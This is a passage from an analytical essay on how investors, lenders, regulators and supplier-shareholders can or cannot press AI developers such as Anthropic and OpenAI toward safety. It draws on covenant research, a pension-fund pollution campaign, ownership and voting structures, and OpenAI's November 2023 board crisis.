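*How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) provides the best-known evidence on covenants, using loans to American companies between 1994 and 2005. Companies that break covenants may be in trouble anyway, which could explain any change in their behaviour. The study therefore compares companies just above and just below a cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity design. A company that must keep its net worth above $1 billion is much the same business at $1.05 billion as at $0.95 billion, but at $0.95 billion its lender can demand the money back.

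Companies cut capital spending by about 13 percent after breaching their loan terms. Lenders rarely had to call in the loan, since the threat was enough to get concessions. The cuts were concentrated where lenders had most reason to distrust managers. Companies borrowing from a lender for the first time cut quarterly investment by 1.7 percent of their capital, compared with 0.2 percent for those with a long-standing lender. The cut was 2.3 percent for companies with a single lender and 0.3 percent for those whose loan was shared by a large group, probably because a group is harder to renegotiate with.

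*Control Rights and Capital Structure* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) found that lenders raised interest rates and reduced credit after a borrower breached a covenant, yet borrowers rarely switched to another lender. The effect was strongest where other sources of money were expensive, as the leverage test would predict. Even the looser covenants typical of riskier debt have some force. They leave shareholders in control but restrict what the company may do after it crosses a threshold, and *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2023) found that investment fell suddenly when companies crossed it.

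Lenders can change what a company does, but these lenders were protecting their loans, and the studies don't show whether anyone outside the company became safer. A developer under pressure from its bank might buy fewer chips, or it might dismiss its safety researchers first. Chava and Roberts also chose covenants that depend on standard accounting figures, which leave little room to dispute a breach. A covenant to develop AI responsibly would be far harder to enforce, because the lender would need somebody else to say when the developer had broken it.

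### A pension fund's campaign against pollution

Shareholders can sometimes get a company to reduce harm to outsiders. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) studies a campaign by New York City's pension system, which the large Californian public pension funds joined. The funds demanded "proxy access", a rule that lets shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. Directors who ignored the funds' environmental concerns could then face a contest for their seats.

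The researchers paired each targeted company with a similar one in the same industry and compared pollution at their plants before and after the campaign. On average, the targeted companies' plants cut their toxic chemical releases by 15 percent relative to the others. Air quality measured within two miles of the plants also improved. Production did not fall, and the companies spent more on equipment and on preventing leaks. Companies that the campaign targeted over other issues, such as executive pay, did not become cleaner, which suggests that directors were responding to the specific demand.

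The companies' profits fell, and so did their share prices when most investors learned of the proposals. The pension funds seem to have obtained something that the average shareholder did not want to pay for. Naaraayanan and colleagues warn that the funds did not choose their targets at random, so the same campaign might achieve less at other companies. Nor could the researchers determine whether the benefits to the public exceeded the costs. The study is still fairly strong evidence that a determined minority of investors can make a company safer for its neighbours, as long as shareholders can vote out its directors.

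Such campaigns have become riskier for large American fund managers. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their holdings in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. The managers denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. Several large managers had already left investor groups that pressed companies on climate change, after Republican politicians accused the groups of collusion. Investors who jointly told AI developers to slow down could face a similar claim, since courts are suspicious of any agreement that makes rivals produce less. A joint request for safety audits would probably be easier to defend.

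### Who owns the developers, and who votes

Anthropic's biggest outside shareholders, Amazon and Google, could not run a campaign like the New York one, because their shares carry no vote on general matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, together worth more than $300 billion at the offer price. Both hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares. The public bought Class A shares, which do have votes, but one share held by the seven founders' company carries 50.1 percent of all votes.

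The founders' majority decides three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust is meant to help the company balance profit against its public purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors therefore can't use their votes to make Anthropic more reckless or more careful.

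| Developer | Large shareholders | Who controls the board |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (November 2026) | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% | The trust elects four directors, the founders' votes decide three |
| OpenAI (October 2025) | Microsoft about 27%, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26% | The foundation |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Founders and large fund managers | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes |
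| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg and large fund managers | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes |

OpenAI's figures date from its reorganisation, and its later share sales will have changed them. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI too was preparing to sell shares to the public. Shareholders of Alphabet and Meta have proposed reports on the risks of AI, but the companies' founders can defeat any of these proposals with their own votes.

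Anthropic's shareholders have one legal right that doesn't depend on winning a vote. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law lets shareholders sue to enforce that duty if they own at least 2 percent of a listed company or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. But the law protects directors who made an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made, so a suit would probably succeed only against extreme neglect.

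### Owners that are also suppliers

Amazon and Google earn money from Anthropic's growth. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121.3 billion with Google over the coming years, whether or not it uses the computing power. The cloud companies also keep a fee when customers buy Claude through them. Lichtenberg reports that these sales, including Microsoft's, brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft, which already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, also bought shares alongside the public offering. If Anthropic slowed down for safety reasons, these companies could lose money as suppliers as well as owners.

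Suppliers that own shares in Anthropic also have influence through their contracts that the shares don't give them. According to Rijo, Google can make up to $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, and other payments depend on how many chips arrive. The reported conditions reward growth, and none concerns safety. Anthropic blacked out much of the text, including the revenue targets, so this account is incomplete. Zinner also cautions that these rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

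Another problem is that Google sells competing models. If it demanded that Anthropic delay a release for safety reasons, Anthropic and competition regulators could reasonably suspect that Google wanted to slow down a rival. Regulators also scrutinize investors' votes and board seats. Microsoft gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while American and European regulators were examining the partnership. Competition law therefore gives the richest investors in AI a reason to stay out of the decisions that a safety enforcer would need to influence.

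Debt doesn't yet give anyone much control over Anthropic. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in October, and the share sale should have raised that to nearly $250 billion. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year from the end of September. Few lenders could put pressure on a company with that much money. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, count $417 billion in future leases. Like loan payments, rent is due even in a bad year. If revenue fell short of expectations, Anthropic could need new lenders quickly, and they could set conditions.

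Other developers have borrowed more directly or left the borrowing to their suppliers. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and arranged about $27 billion more through a joint venture for a data centre in Louisiana. Public bonds generally have fewer and looser covenants than bank loans, so the buyers have little say in how Meta develops AI. Oracle and other companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI. The lenders have contracts with these companies, not with OpenAI, and mainly care that OpenAI keeps paying the rent.

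### OpenAI in November 2023

In the best-documented case of investors affecting who ran a frontier developer, their influence worked against a board with a safety mission. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to ensure that advanced AI benefited humanity, and investors had no vote in choosing them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a board seat.

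On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of this shortly before the public did. Three days later, it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Within five days of his removal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to remove him had agreed to leave.

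The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the company could not work without its staff. Microsoft could employ them and already had the computers they needed. By the leverage test, the board's decision failed because an investor gave employees an attractive alternative.

Accounts differ on how much safety had to do with Altman's dismissal. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Investors may have wanted mainly to save a valuable company from collapse, and employees had their own reasons to support Altman. But a board that tried to stop a dangerous project would face the same threat.

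Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, had agreed to a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Clear public examples of an investor enforcing a safety condition against a frontier developer are hard to find, although some could be in private contracts.

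### Backing that could change investors' behaviour

Requiring more disclosure would be the easiest change. American rules let a company black out contract terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial. Regulators could require developers to publish every safety condition attached to their funding, and to report each time an investor waives one. That would make it harder for an investor to advertise a condition and then ignore it. Disclosure would have little effect on investors who know the risks and prefer growth. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's filing already warned investors that the company expects to lose to rivals unless its AI can speed up its own development.

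Liability could give owners a stronger reason to act by putting more than their investment at risk. The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' pollution. Subsidiaries of the parents that gained the most protection then increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent, mainly because they invested less in controlling pollution.

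But a law that held only controlling owners liable would miss Anthropic's richest investors, Amazon and Google, because they have no votes. It would fall on the founders, who have the votes but could never pay for a catastrophe. Such a law would give investors another reason to avoid control. American banks reacted with alarm in 1990 when a court suggested that a lender able to influence a borrower's handling of waste might have to pay for the clean-up. Congress changed the law in 1996 to protect lenders that do not take part in management.

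Kraakman, who set out the conditions for gatekeeper liability, proposed a different rule with Henry Hansmann in 1991. Each shareholder would pay part of any damages the company could not afford, in proportion to its holding, even if it had no vote. If Anthropic left $100 billion of damages unpaid, Amazon would owe $14.6 billion and Google $13.4 billion. Both could pay and would want to inspect Anthropic's safety work before investing more. The rule would also make capital more expensive for careful developers, and some investors would move their shares into companies with no other assets to avoid paying.

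Lenders would be more useful if someone else decided when a developer had broken a safety rule. A loan could require the developer to keep a valid certificate from a licensed auditor, just as a compute provider could require one before a large training run. The auditor would then face the same pressure as the rating agencies that hesitated to make their clients' loans more expensive, so the developer should not choose the auditor.

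Governments can also set conditions when a company needs their money or permission. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the United States can reclaim its subsidies from a chipmaker that expands certain production in China within ten years, so the government keeps some leverage after it pays. OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025 needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. They obtained a commitment that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the nonprofit also kept the power to halt a release. SoftBank's money also depended on the reorganisation, so OpenAI stood to lose billions of dollars if it refused the attorneys general's terms.
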